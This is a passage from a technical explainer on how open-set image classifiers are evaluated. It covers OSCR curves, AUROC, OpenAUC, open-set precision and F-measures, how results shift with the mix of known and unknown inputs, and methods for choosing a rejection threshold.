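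Each successive increase in θ rejects fewer unknown inputs per correct answer lost. Raising θ from 0 to 0.5 rejects 300 unknown inputs and loses 10 correct answers, a ratio of 30 to 1. The ratio falls to about 8 to 1 in the next step and about 3 to 1 in the one after. The last step, from 0.9 to 0.99, rejects 170 unknown inputs and loses 240 correct answers, a ratio of less than 1 to 1. This pattern is common because most inputs with low scores are unknown or mislabelled, and a rising threshold rejects these before it reaches the scores that correctly labelled inputs typically get.

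### The OSCR curve

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots CCR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal, with one point for each threshold. In the worked example, θ = 0 gives the point at the far right, where FPR is 100% and CCR is 95%. Raising θ moves the point left and down, with CCR falling to 94% at an FPR of 70%, 91% at 45%, 84% at 25% and 60% at 8%. The curve is almost flat on the right and steep on the left. A perfect rejector would keep it flat at 95% down to an FPR of zero. The height of the right-hand end is the closed-set accuracy, so only a better classifier could raise it.

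Dhamija and colleagues designed the OSCR curve to fix two faults in earlier plots of accuracy against the threshold. One is that rescaling the scores changes the plot. They took a published method, squared its probabilities and drew the plot again. The squared version looked better, although squaring keeps the inputs in the same order, so both versions offer the same choices between accepting and rejecting and have the same OSCR curve. For the same reason, the curve allows a fair comparison between a network whose probabilities cluster near 1 and one whose probabilities are lower throughout.

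The older plots also treated all unknown inputs as one extra class and computed accuracy over all inputs, so the result depended on how many unknown inputs the test contained. CCR is computed only on known inputs and FPR only on unknown ones, so doubling the number of unknown test inputs of the same kinds leaves the expected curve unchanged.

The part of the curve that matters depends on what happens to accepted inputs. Palechor and colleagues care most about low FPRs when a person has to review each accepted case, because every false positive adds to that person's work. In an automated system with low security needs, a high CCR may matter more. Papers often plot FPR on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 1% to 10% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%.

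Some curves stop before they reach low FPRs because some unknown inputs have a stored probability of exactly 1. If 2% of unknown inputs have that score, no threshold on the network's MSP can bring the FPR below 2% unless the system rejects every input, including the known ones.

### Single numbers for a whole curve

Researchers who compare many methods usually want one number for each, most commonly the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This curve resembles the OSCR curve, but its vertical axis shows the share of known inputs that the system accepts, whether or not it labels them correctly. The area equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, with ties counting as half. For the Baltic Sea animal plankton, the AUROC was 0.92 because the known image scored higher in 92% of pairs. An uninformative score gives an AUROC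 of 0.5.

Joining the points of the worked example with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.86. The AUROC would be the same if the classifier mislabeled every known input but assigned each label the same probability as before, even though CCR would be zero at every threshold. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* "vigorously" discourages AUROC for this reason, and includes it only to show that it can lead to wrong conclusions.

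Another widely used metric is the FPR at the threshold where the system accepts 95% of known inputs, often written FPR95. In the example, that threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the FPR there is about 53%. FPR95 describes a system that somebody could run, which AUROC does not, but neither metric measures whether the accepted known inputs get the right label. At this threshold, the example system accepts and correctly labels about 92% of all known inputs, and accepts but mislabels another 3%.

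The area under the OSCR curve, about 0.84 in the example, takes the labels into account. The curve is highest at its right-hand end, where it equals the closed-set accuracy (0.95 here), so the area cannot exceed that accuracy. Many papers call this area "OSCR", and *Large-Scale Evaluation* criticizes them for often not saying how they computed it.

*OpenAUC* gives the area a simple meaning. Suppose θ falls gradually from 1. Each time it passes the score of an unknown input, the FPR goes up by one step, and the area grows by a strip as high as the CCR at that threshold. That height is the share of known inputs that have the right label and score higher than this particular unknown input. Adding up the strips gives

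$$\text{OpenAUC} = P\big(\text{the known input has the right label and scores higher than the unknown one}\big)$$

for a random known input and a random unknown one. When the score is the MSP and there are no ties, this is the same number as the area under the OSCR curve. The paper's definition also covers systems that take the label from one part of a model and the rejection score from another. It also leads to a quantity that a network can be trained to improve directly, which is hard with an area computed by ranking and counting.

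The area equals the closed-set accuracy multiplied by the probability that a correctly labelled known input scores higher than an unknown one. In the example, the area of 0.84 is 0.95 times 0.88. The second factor is a little higher than the AUROC of 0.86 because it leaves out the mislabelled inputs, which tend to score low. The area cannot exceed the AUROC, because the AUROC also counts pairs in which the known input is mislabelled.

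*OpenAUC* proves that closed-set accuracy and AUROC, reported side by side, do not give the same information as the area under the OSCR curve. Suppose a classifier labels one photograph of a dog "dog" with an MSP of 0.9, labels another "cat" with an MSP of 0.7, and gives a photograph of a fox an MSP of 0.8. A threshold of 0.85 then accepts only the correctly labelled dog. If the two dogs' scores are swapped, any threshold that rejects the fox also rejects the correctly labelled dog, and a threshold of 0.85 accepts only the mislabelled one. Closed-set accuracy and AUROC are one half in both cases, but the area under the OSCR curve drops from one half to zero.

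### Measured curves

Van den Bergh and colleagues measured OSCR curves for networks trained from scratch on known classes only, with the MSP as the score. For their small test, they drew four known classes from CIFAR-10 and either 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, a companion collection with 100 other classes, and averaged the results over five random draws. For their large tests, they used Palechor and colleagues' three ImageNet tests. In the hardest, the known and unknown classes both include animals, plants and objects from the same broad categories.

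| Known classes | Unknown classes | CCR at 100% FPR | CCR at 10% FPR | CCR at 1% FPR | AUROC | Area under OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 97.0% | 84.5% | 63.8% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 97.1% | 79.4% | 54.2% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 116 dogs | 166 non-animals | 77.4% | 71.8% | 53.4% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 30 hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals | 74.0% | 50.5% | 21.8% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
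| 151 mixed | 164 mixed | 85.7% | 64.9% | 21.4% | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The column for 100% FPR gives each classifier's accuracy when it rejects nothing. Reducing the FPR to 10% lowers the dog classifier's CCR by only 5.6 percentage points, because few non-animals score as high as a typical dog. The same reduction lowers the hunting-dog classifier's CCR by 23.5 points and the mixed classifier's by 20.8. At 1% FPR, the mixed classifier has the lowest CCR of the three ImageNet networks, although it had the highest closed-set accuracy. It correctly classifies about one in five known images at that setting.

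On CIFAR, going from 10 to 50 unknown classes while keeping the same known classes lowers CCR by about five points at 10% FPR and by about ten at 1%. FPR is the share of unknown images accepted as known, so adding more unknown images would not by itself lower CCR. The 50 classes must therefore include a higher proportion of images that receive high known-class probabilities. At a low FPR, a few classes with many such images can determine the threshold.

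The figures for low FPRs are also less certain. Across the five CIFAR draws with 10 unknown classes, the standard deviation of CCR is 0.7 points at 100% FPR, 2.4 at 10% and 5.1 at 1%. The hunting-dog test has 2,750 unknown images, so an FPR of 1% means accepting about 27 of them, and 0.1% about three. No threshold reaches 0.1% in the hunting-dog or mixed test, because too many unknown images share the highest score. A threshold does reach 0.1% in the dog test, and CCR at that threshold is 22.7%.

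All these CCRs use the threshold that gives the stated FPR on the test set's unknown images. A developer without those images has to choose θ another way and may get a different combination of CCR and FPR.

Similarity between known and unknown classes matters within narrower subjects too. *SmoothOperator* tested networks on bird species, aircraft variants and car models. It held back half of the classes in each collection as unknown and sorted them into easy and hard groups. With plain training and the MSP, the area under the OSCR curve for cars was 0.83 against easy unknowns and 0.76 against hard ones. For birds it was 0.59 and 0.56. The drop for birds is smaller, but both scores are so low that even the easy unknowns would cause trouble.

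The first published OSCR curves showed how sharply CCR can fall as the threshold rises. In 2018, Dhamija and colleagues tested their small digit network, which had two features per image, on about 10,000 Devanagari characters. Its CCR was 90% at 10% FPR but only 8% at 1%. Against letters from NotMNIST, a collection of printed letters in many typefaces, the same network had a CCR of 83% at 10% FPR and 50% at 1%. The two curves cross, so no single number could show that Devanagari was the easier set of unknowns at 10% FPR but much the harder one at 1%.

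### Should anyone average over thresholds?

A deployed system uses one threshold, or at most a few, but AUROC and the area under the OSCR curve average over all possible thresholds, including ones nobody would choose. *Large-Scale Evaluation* makes this objection to the area under the OSCR curve. An application needs a specific θ, typically one that gives a tolerable FPR, and the area does not help find it.

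Averaging over all FPRs can hide large differences at low FPRs. On ImageNet, the mixed classifier has a larger area than the dog classifier, 0.78 against 0.76, but its CCR is 7 points lower at 10% FPR and 32 points lower at 1%. The area weights all FPRs equally, so nine tenths of the weight falls on FPRs above 10%, where the system accepts more than one unknown input in ten. Over most of that range, CCR stays close to closed-set accuracy, and the mixed classifier has the larger area because its closed-set accuracy is higher.

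Those two classifiers have different tasks, but the same thing can happen with a single task and network. On the mixed classes, van den Bergh and colleagues also scored inputs by the largest logit instead of the MSP. The largest logit had a slightly higher AUROC (0.877 against 0.864) and almost the same area under the OSCR curve (0.779 against 0.781), but at 1% FPR its CCR was 14.6%, compared with 21.4% for the MSP. Choosing between the two scores by AUROC would therefore select the worse one for uses that need an FPR this low.

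*Large-Scale Evaluation* also objects that curves that stop early cover different ranges of the FPR axis, so their areas are not strictly comparable. This is correct, but the effect on the area is often small. If a curve stops at an FPR of 0.5%, the missing piece can add at most 0.005. The paper instead adds up the CCR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, counting zero at any FPR the curve does not reach. For the networks of van den Bergh and colleagues, this sum is about 2.25 for the dogs and 1.72 for the mixed classes, whereas the mixed classes have the larger area. The sum still averages over thresholds, but it gives far more weight to low FPRs than the area does.

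*OpenAUC*, which appeared two years before this criticism, defends averaging because the best threshold depends on the share of inputs that will be unknown, which nobody knows during training. In the worked example, with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, raising θ from 0 to 0.5 rejects 30 unknowns for each correct answer lost. If only one input in a hundred were unknown, the same step would lose more than three correct answers for each unknown rejected. A benchmark with one fixed threshold would build in a guess about this share, and that guess could make a method look good or bad. The paper also argues for a single number so that researchers can rank methods and train networks to improve it.

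This is a good reason not to judge every method at one fixed θ, but it does not justify giving all FPRs equal weight, as *OpenAUC* acknowledges. Its example is self-driving, which needs to catch nearly all unknown objects, so performance at high FPRs is irrelevant and including it can bias the result. It suggests a partial OpenAUC that covers only a chosen range of FPRs, although this would be harder to optimise.

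One of the paper's own theorems shows how little the full area promises about any single threshold. Let k be the area and r the known rejection rate at some θ. Pair each known input with each unknown one. In a share r × FPR of the pairs, the system rejects the known input and accepts the unknown one, so the unknown input must have the higher score. None of these pairs counts towards the area, which gives

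$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{1-k}{r}$$

For the worked example, 1 − k is about 0.16. At θ = 0.9, the system rejects 15% of known inputs, and the bound allows any FPR. At θ = 0.99, it rejects 39.8%, and the bound limits the FPR to 41%, while the actual FPR is 8%. An engineer who knew only that the area was 0.84 could not distinguish these results from much worse ones.

Recent work often reports both the area under a curve and the result at a fixed operating point. *SmoothOperator* uses the area under the OSCR curve as its main measure, and adds the CCR at an FPR of 5% because many safety-critical applications need a fixed operating point. This CCR is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a classifier, provided that a 5% FPR is acceptable and the unknown inputs in the test resemble those the system will receive.

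## How to read precision and recall when unknown inputs are present

Many papers report precision and recall instead of CCR and FPR. Both terms come from tasks that look for one kind of case, called the positive class, such as spam in a mailbox. Precision (P) is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of actual positives that it finds. The F-measure, or F1, is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. For a system that can answer "unknown", researchers choose the positive class in at least three ways, and each gives different precision and recall for the same test results.

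### What counts as a positive

Known-label precision and recall take the known labels as the positives. A true positive is a known input that gets its right label. Every other accepted input is a false positive, whether it is a mislabelled known input or an unknown one:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{known inputs accepted with the right label}}{\text{all accepted inputs}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{known inputs accepted with the right label}}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

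This recall is the CCR under another name.

Flag precision and recall take "unknown" as the positive class, as if the system were an alarm for unlisted classes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{unknown inputs rejected}}{\text{all rejected inputs}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{unknown inputs rejected}}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

This recall is the URR.

The K + 1 average treats "unknown" as one more class beside the K known ones. Each class i has its own true positives, false positives and false negatives, and the average runs over all of them:

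$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FP_i} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FN_i}$$

Some papers instead pool the counts of all K + 1 classes before dividing. Every input has one true class and gets one answer, so pooled precision and pooled recall both equal the share of all inputs that the system answers correctly. Cruz and colleagues call this share open-set accuracy (OSA) and write it as α·CCR + (1 − α)·URR, where α is again the share of known inputs.

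The worked example, with its 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown inputs, gives these values:

| θ | Known-label precision | Known-label recall | Known-label F1 | Flag precision | Flag recall | Flag F1 | Pooled K + 1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 95% | 0.633 | none rejected | 0% | 0 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 94% | 0.701 | 93.8% | 30% | 0.455 | 0.620 |
| 0.7 | 65.7% | 91% | 0.763 | 89.4% | 55% | 0.681 | 0.730 |
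| 0.9 | 76.4% | 84% | 0.800 | 83.3% | 75% | 0.789 | 0.795 |
| 0.99 | 88.0% | 60% | 0.713 | 69.8% | 92% | 0.794 | 0.760 |

At θ = 0.9, the system accepts 1,100 inputs and labels 840 of them correctly, so known-label precision is 76.4%. It rejects 900 inputs, 750 of them unknown, so flag precision is 83.3%. Raising θ increases known-label precision and lowers flag precision, so a claim of "high precision" could describe a strict or a lenient threshold.

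Known-label F1 is highest at θ = 0.9, but flag F1 is slightly higher at 0.99. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 rejects 170 more unknown inputs and 248 more known ones. The additional unknowns caught raise flag F1 slightly more than the additional false alarms lower it, but known-label recall drops from 84% to 60%.

*Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) reports several of these measures on simulated data for an ordinary random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest's accuracy on known classes was 100%, but it could not reject any input, so its precision and recall for the unknown class were both 0. Its accuracy over all inputs was 35%, and its pooled known-label F1 was 0.52.

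### Checking what a rate divides by

False positive rates need the same care, since papers that take "unknown" as the positive class reverse the term and count rejected known inputs. At θ = 0.9 in the example, the reversed rate is 15%, compared with 25% for the FPR defined earlier. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) defines a false positive as an unknown input that the system wrongly keeps as known. Where a paper gives no definition, a reader can consider a system that accepts every input, for which the rate is 100% if false positives are accepted unknowns and 0% if they are rejected known inputs. A rate that falls as θ rises must also be the share of unknowns accepted, because the share of known inputs rejected cannot fall.

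Sometimes a metric's formula does not match its name. *Class Information Guided Reconstruction for Automatic Modulation Open-Set Recognition* (2023), a paper on recognising how a radio signal encodes its data, defines "TPR" as correctly identified unknowns divided by the sum of those and incorrectly identified knowns. If "identified" means sorted into known or unknown, the example gives 750/(750 + 150), or 83.3%, which is flag precision. The paper's "FPR" gives 250/(250 + 850), or 22.7%, which is the share of accepted inputs that are unknown. Both denominators mix known and unknown inputs, so both figures change with the ratio of known to unknown inputs in the test set.

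The same paper's F-measure adds all accepted unknowns to the denominators of both precision and recall for every known class. With ten classes of 100 known inputs each and errors spread evenly, the formula as printed gives about 0.25 at θ = 0.9, compared with a known-label F1 of 0.80.

Accuracy on known inputs can also be misleading. The formula in Geng and colleagues includes true negatives, so each known input counts as one yes-or-no decision per class. With ten known classes, the example has 10,000 such decisions at θ = 0.9. The 150 rejected inputs cause one wrong decision each and the 10 mislabelled ones cause two each, so the accuracy is 98.3%, although CCR is 84%. Rejecting every input would still give an accuracy of 90%.

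### The open-set F-measure

Mendes Júnior, Bondi and colleagues (2019), in *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification*, set the known-label and K + 1 versions beside each other. Their systems had to name the camera model behind a photograph if it was one of 18 known models, and reject the photograph otherwise. They use the name "open-set F-measure" for the known-label version, which Mendes Júnior had proposed with other colleagues two years earlier. It comes in two forms. The micro form pools the counts of the known classes before dividing:

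$$P_{\text{micro}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} TP_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}(TP_i+FP_i)} \qquad R_{\text{micro}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} TP_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}(TP_i+FN_i)}$$

The macro form divides within each class and then averages:

$$P_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FP_i} \qquad R_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{TP_i}{TP_i+FN_i}$$

In both, the sums stop at K. An accepted unknown still counts, as a false positive for whichever class it was assigned to, and a rejected known input counts as a false negative for its true class. A correctly rejected unknown appears nowhere. Geng and colleagues defend this on the ground that the classifier had no representative examples of the unknown classes to learn from, so calling such a rejection a true positive makes no sense. Mendes Júnior and colleagues add that the unknown classes do not form a single positive class. (*A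 Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* repeats the formulas, but its warning against scoring "unknown" like any other class seems to have lost the word "not", so it reads as an instruction to do so.)

The camera results give a more practical reason. WSVM, a support vector machine variant, identified the correct camera for only 3% of photographs from known cameras and rejected 99% of photographs from unknown cameras. Its open-set micro F-measure was 0.05, but its pooled K + 1 F-measure was 0.79. The published figures imply that about 79% of the test photographs came from unknown cameras, so a system that rejected every photograph would have scored marginally better on the pooled measure. A one-class support vector machine scored 0.84 on that measure while identifying 39% of known-camera photographs correctly. The system with the best average of CCR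 and URR identified 86% correctly but scored lower, at 0.81.

Because the open-set F-measure ignores correct rejections, it can give two systems the same score even when one makes fewer errors, as *OpenAUC* shows. Suppose cat and dog are known classes and fox is unknown. One system labels a dog "cat" and rejects a fox, so it gets one of the two inputs right. Another rejects the dog and labels the fox "cat", so it gets both wrong. Their F-measures are equal because each system has one false negative for "dog" and one false positive for "cat".

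*OpenAUC* calls the conditions for this problem mild, but each swap needs a known input that the system accepted with a wrong label, and an accurate classifier has few of those. The worked example has ten such inputs at θ = 0.9, so swaps could raise FPR from 25% to 26% at most without changing the F-measure. The weakness matters more for classifiers that often confuse their known classes.

### Micro and macro averaging

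Micro averaging gives each input the same weight, so large classes dominate. Macro averaging gives each class the same weight, so a rare plankton species counts as much as a common one. The two averages can differ even when all known classes are the same size, because the classifier may assign more unknown inputs to some classes than to others.

Suppose the worked example has ten known classes of 100 inputs each. At θ = 0.9, the system gets 84 right in every class, and each label also goes to one input from another known class. If the 250 accepted unknowns are spread evenly across the labels, every class has a precision of 76.4%, so macro and micro precision are both 76.4%. If all 250 get the same label, that class's precision is 84/335, or 25.1%, and the other nine have 98.8%. Macro precision rises to 91.4%, while micro precision stays at 76.4%. The plankton classifiers described earlier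 made similarly lopsided errors, labelling most bivalves as gastropods, so a biologist counting gastropods could not rely on a high macro precision.

There are also two ways to compute macro-F1 from class results. Mendes Júnior and colleagues average precision and recall across classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives 0.876 in the lopsided case. Averaging the ten per-class F1 values gives 0.856.

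Neither average shows how much the classes differ, and CCR doesn't either. *GHOST* (2025) finds that accuracy varies greatly between known classes as a system rejects more unknowns, and warns that this could be unfair to the weaker classes.

### How precision depends on the share of unknown inputs

Of N inputs, αN are known and (1 − α)N are unknown. Let W be the share of known inputs that the system accepts with a wrong label. The system then accepts αN·CCR known inputs with the right label, αN·W with a wrong one, and (1 − α)N·FPR unknown inputs. Dividing the first number by the sum of all three cancels N:

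$$\text{known-label precision} = \frac{\alpha\,\text{CCR}}{\alpha\,(\text{CCR}+W) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Writing R for the known rejection rate, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\text{URR}}{(1-\alpha)\,\text{URR} + \alpha R}$$

A different α therefore changes both precisions without any change to the classifier or the threshold. These are the known-label figures for the worked example at three ratios of known to unknown inputs:

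| θ | Recall | Precision at 9:1 | Precision at 1:1 | Precision at 1:9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85.5% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 88.9% | 56.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 92.4% | 65.7% | 18.3% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 95.7% | 76.4% | 27.1% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 98.2% | 88.0% | 45.4% |

At θ = 0.9, an assigned known-class label is correct 95.7% of the time when nine in ten inputs are known, and 27.1% of the time when nine in ten are unknown. Flag precision, the share of rejected inputs that are unknown, rises from 35.7% at a known-to-unknown ratio of 9:1 to 83.3% at 1:1 and 97.8% at 1:9. When unknowns are rare, most rejected inputs are known ones that scored below the threshold.

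Recall stays the same because it is either the CCR or the URR, and each is computed from only one of the two groups. The formulas assume that only the proportion of unknown inputs changes, not the kinds of unknown input.

F1 also depends on the ratio of known to unknown inputs, because it is calculated from precision. Of the five thresholds in the example, the one with the highest known-label F1 is 0.7 at a ratio of 9:1, 0.9 at 1:1 and 0.99 at 1:9.

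The ratio of unknown to known inputs in a benchmark often depends on how many classes its designers set aside as unknown. Geng and colleagues compared methods on a collection of letters, using ten letters as known classes and first 8, then 16 others as unknown. They tested on 40% of the examples of each known class but on all examples of the unknown classes, so the first test had about two unknown inputs per known one and the second had about four. The micro F-measure of one method, P<sub>I</sub>-SVM, fell from 0.909 to 0.842. The F-measure of a classifier with a constant CCR of 95%, W of 2% and FPR of 6% would fall from 0.909 to 0.860. The larger number of unknown inputs could therefore explain most of P<sub>I</sub>-SVM's drop, even if the added letters were no harder to reject.

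### Converting a published precision

A reader who knows the test's mix of known and unknown inputs can calculate what the precision would be with a different mix. This is easier for flag precision, whose odds, P/(1 − P), are proportional to the ratio of unknown to known inputs. In the example, a flag precision of 83.3% means odds of 5 to 1. If the ratio of unknowns to knowns falls from 1:1 to 1:9, the odds fall to 5/9, which is a precision of 35.7%.

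For known labels, the first step is to recover the FPR from the published precision P, the recall (CCR) and the test's own α:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\text{CCR}}{P} - \text{CCR} - W\right)$$

The second step is to put this FPR into the precision formula, along with the α expected in use. At θ = 0.9, the bracket is 1.10 − 0.84 − 0.01 = 0.25, so the FPR is 25%, as expected.

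Papers often leave out W, but it must lie between zero and the closed-set error rate, because any wrong label the system accepts would also be wrong if it couldn't reject inputs. In the example, the closed-set error is 5%, so the precision at 9:1 must be between 92.0% and 96.7%, and the exact value is 95.7%.

The camera study shows how much the share of unknown inputs can affect precision on real data. One of its systems, which rejected photographs by thresholding softmax probabilities, named 72% of the known-camera photographs correctly and rejected 85% of the unknown-camera ones. Its open-set micro F-measure was 0.63. Four in five test photographs came from unknown cameras, so these figures imply a known-label precision of about 55%. With equal numbers of photographs from known and unknown cameras, the same system at the same threshold would have a precision of about 83% and an F-measure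 of 0.77.

The conversion needs micro precision and assumes that the known classes keep their relative frequencies. Macro precision averages a separate ratio for each class, so converting it would require knowing how many unknown inputs the classifier assigned to each class. If a paper gives CCR, W and FPR at a stated threshold, a reader can calculate micro precision directly for any mix of known and unknown inputs.

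### Should "unknown" be one more class?

The K + 1 macro-F1 is common in work on image recognition. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) uses macro-F1 to compare methods on tests whose unknown images come from other collections. Palechor and colleagues object to how researchers often compute the K + 1 version. In the procedure they describe, each class has its own threshold, so the same input can count as several known classes and as unknown. Researchers may also tune these thresholds on the test set and report only the highest F1. The measure also requires a probability of being unknown, which a plain softmax classifier does not supply. Cruz and colleagues also object to the multiple thresholds and add that wrong answers on unknown inputs become easy to overlook.

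Using a single threshold avoids most of these problems. *Recursive Counterfactual Deconfounding for Object Recognition* (2023) sets the threshold so that the system recognises 90% of validation images as known, then computes macro-F1 over K + 1 classes, which are the K known classes plus "unknown". Each test image gets one label, and the rejection rule assigns "unknown" without needing a probability for it.

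Palechor and colleagues' other objection still applies after the change. The measure treats all classes alike, although accepting an unknown input can have very different consequences from confusing two known classes. The weighting is also arbitrary. With 150 known classes, "unknown" has a weight of 1/151, even if half of all inputs are unknown. Accepted unknowns do affect the measure, however, because they reduce the precision of the known classes.

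Supporters can answer that the system does give K + 1 different answers. In open-intent detection, for example, a customer-service chatbot sorts requests by purpose, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card, and passes anything else to a person. A needless "unknown" takes up staff time, and a missed one can start the wrong procedure, so developers want a score that covers both errors. Papers in that field commonly report macro-F1 over all K + 1 classes and add separate F1 scores for the known classes and the unknown one, which makes the arbitrary weighting less of a problem.

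Macro averaging also keeps a large group of unknown inputs from dominating the result. The WSVM classifier that recognised 3% of known-camera photographs scored 0.79 on the pooled K + 1 measure but 0.13 on the macro version. Its open-set macro F-measure, which does not count "unknown" as a class, was also low at 0.07.

Cruz and colleagues' own open-set accuracy gives credit for rejected unknowns and equals the pooled K + 1 F1. They argue that an engineer usually has a rough estimate of how many known and unknown inputs to expect, and can set α accordingly. *COSTARR* (2025) uses open-set accuracy as its main measure, with the threshold chosen before the test. The camera results show why α should come from the intended use, and why the score should be compared with 1 − α, the score of a system that rejects everything.

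### Precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses one for models that match images to written class names. Its positives are the known inputs that the model labels correctly when it cannot reject, and its negatives are unknown inputs that receive a known label. Mislabelled known inputs are left out. In the worked example at θ = 0.9, these definitions give a recall of 840/950, or 88.4%, and a precision of 840/1,090, or 77.1%, both a little higher than the known-label figures.

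The paper uses this curve partly because it changes with the number of negatives. This helps when the test has the same mix as the intended use, since precision then describes what users will see. Otherwise the curve shows the wrong precision for that use along its whole length. In the table of three mixes above, precision at every recall and the area under the curve both drop as unknowns become more common.

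The mix of known and unknown inputs can also change which of two systems has the larger area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose neither system ever mislabels a known input. System A accepts 1% of unknowns at any recall up to 50%, and 90% of them beyond that. System B accepts 10% at every recall. With nine known inputs to each unknown one, the areas are 0.933 for A and 0.950 for B. With nine unknown inputs to each known one, they are 0.373 for A and 0.328 for B. Under both mixes, A has the higher precision at 50% recall and B has the higher precision at 80% recall, so an engineer who needs 80% recall should choose B even where A has the larger area.

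Dhamija and colleagues found the same problem in real curves from a contest to predict ad clicks. The algorithm with the largest area under its curve was best at almost no level of recall. At a precision of 0.8, a second algorithm had higher recall despite its smaller area. A third had the same area as the second but never exceeded a precision of 0.5. They also criticise the practice in object detection of replacing dips in the curve with a higher precision from elsewhere on it, which makes the area too large.

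*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* reports the area, precision at 95% recall, and recall at 95% precision. Precision at a fixed recall can be converted to another mix as before, with W set to zero because mislabelled known inputs do not count. Recall at a fixed precision cannot be converted from that one point. A different mix needs a different threshold to reach 95% precision, and finding the recall at that threshold requires the rest of the curve.

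## Choosing a threshold without having seen the unknown classes

An engineer preparing a classifier for use has examples of the known classes, and perhaps of some other classes, but none of the unknown classes it will encounter. The available data determine which procedures the engineer can use and what each can guarantee.

### Limiting the known rejection rate

The least demanding procedure needs only known-class examples held out from training. The engineer decides what share of known inputs the system may reject, then sets θ at the corresponding position in the sorted validation scores. With 999 examples and a limit of 5%, θ is the 50th lowest MSP.

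To see why, add one new known input to the 999, which makes 1,000 scores. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks. The system rejects the input when its score is below the 50th lowest validation score, which happens when it holds one of the 50 lowest ranks. The probability of that is 50/1,000, or exactly 5%, and ties can only make it smaller. For n examples and a limit ε, θ is the kth lowest score, where

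$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With fewer than 19 examples and a 5% limit, k is zero, and the only safe choice is to accept everything.

This is the argument behind conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn the ranks of validation scores into guarantees. The guarantees hold for any network and any shape of score distribution, provided that validation examples and future known inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Photographs from a new camera would break that assumption.

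The 5% is also an average over all the validation sets the engineer might have drawn. For 95% of sets of 999 examples, the true known rejection rate at the 50th lowest score falls between about 3.7% and 6.4%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5% can use the 39th lowest score instead.

The guarantee covers known inputs only, because no unknown input entered the calculation. In results from Cruz and colleagues, one large ImageNet network, with thresholds that accepted 95% of known images, accepted 37% of the unknown images from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, and 64% of those from a set of ImageNet classes outside its thousand known ones. An engineer who had fixed only the known rejection rate could not have known which figure to expect.

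### Limiting the FPR on surrogate unknowns

When accepting an unknown input is a worse mistake than rejecting a known one, the engineer may prefer to limit the FPR, which requires surrogate unknowns. With 1,000 surrogates and a limit of 1%, the engineer sets θ to the tenth highest surrogate score, so that the system accepts ten surrogates.

Ten acceptances are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With 10 in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. One acceptance in 100 also gives an estimate of 1%, but the interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, the engineer with 1,000 surrogates would have to set θ at the fifth highest score. This would reject more known inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly, though a larger surrogate set would reduce that loss.

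These intervals assume that the surrogates are independent draws. A thousand frames from ten videos carry much less information than a thousand separate photographs, and a thousand images from ten classes give little information about how FPR varies from class to class. More importantly, the intervals apply only to surrogates of the same kind. Collecting more of them narrows the interval around the surrogate FPR but doesn't bring it closer to the FPR on the real unknowns. Several dissimilar surrogate collections are therefore more useful than one large one. The engineer can compute the FPR for each collection and choose a θ that keeps the highest one within the limit.

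### Holding out known classes

An engineer with no examples of unknown classes can treat some of the known classes as unknown. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, recommend this for choosing their classifier's threshold, which applies to scores that fall with distance from selected training examples. Each round of the procedure, called cross-class validation, leaves out some known classes and looks for the threshold that best balances accuracy on the remaining classes with rejection of the ones left out.

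For a neural network with ten classes, an engineer might leave out two at a time, training five networks on eight classes each so that every class serves once as an unknown. This takes far more computing than sorting a list of scores. If the networks start from a model that somebody else trained, that model's training data may have included the held-out classes, in which case they are not really unseen.

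The thresholds from these rounds were chosen for eight-class networks and may not suit the final ten-class network, because the MSP depends on the list of classes, as the fox example showed. The engineer can instead carry over the rejection rate on known inputs. If the best threshold in the rounds rejects about 8% of known inputs, the engineer can set θ on the final network so that it also rejects 8% of them.

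Held-out classes come from the same subject as the known ones, so they are good substitutes for unknown classes if, for example, a bird classifier will only be shown other birds. They are a poor model of other kinds of input. A biologist can't use held-out plankton species to measure how well a threshold rejects bubbles and fibres.

### Maximising accuracy or minimising cost

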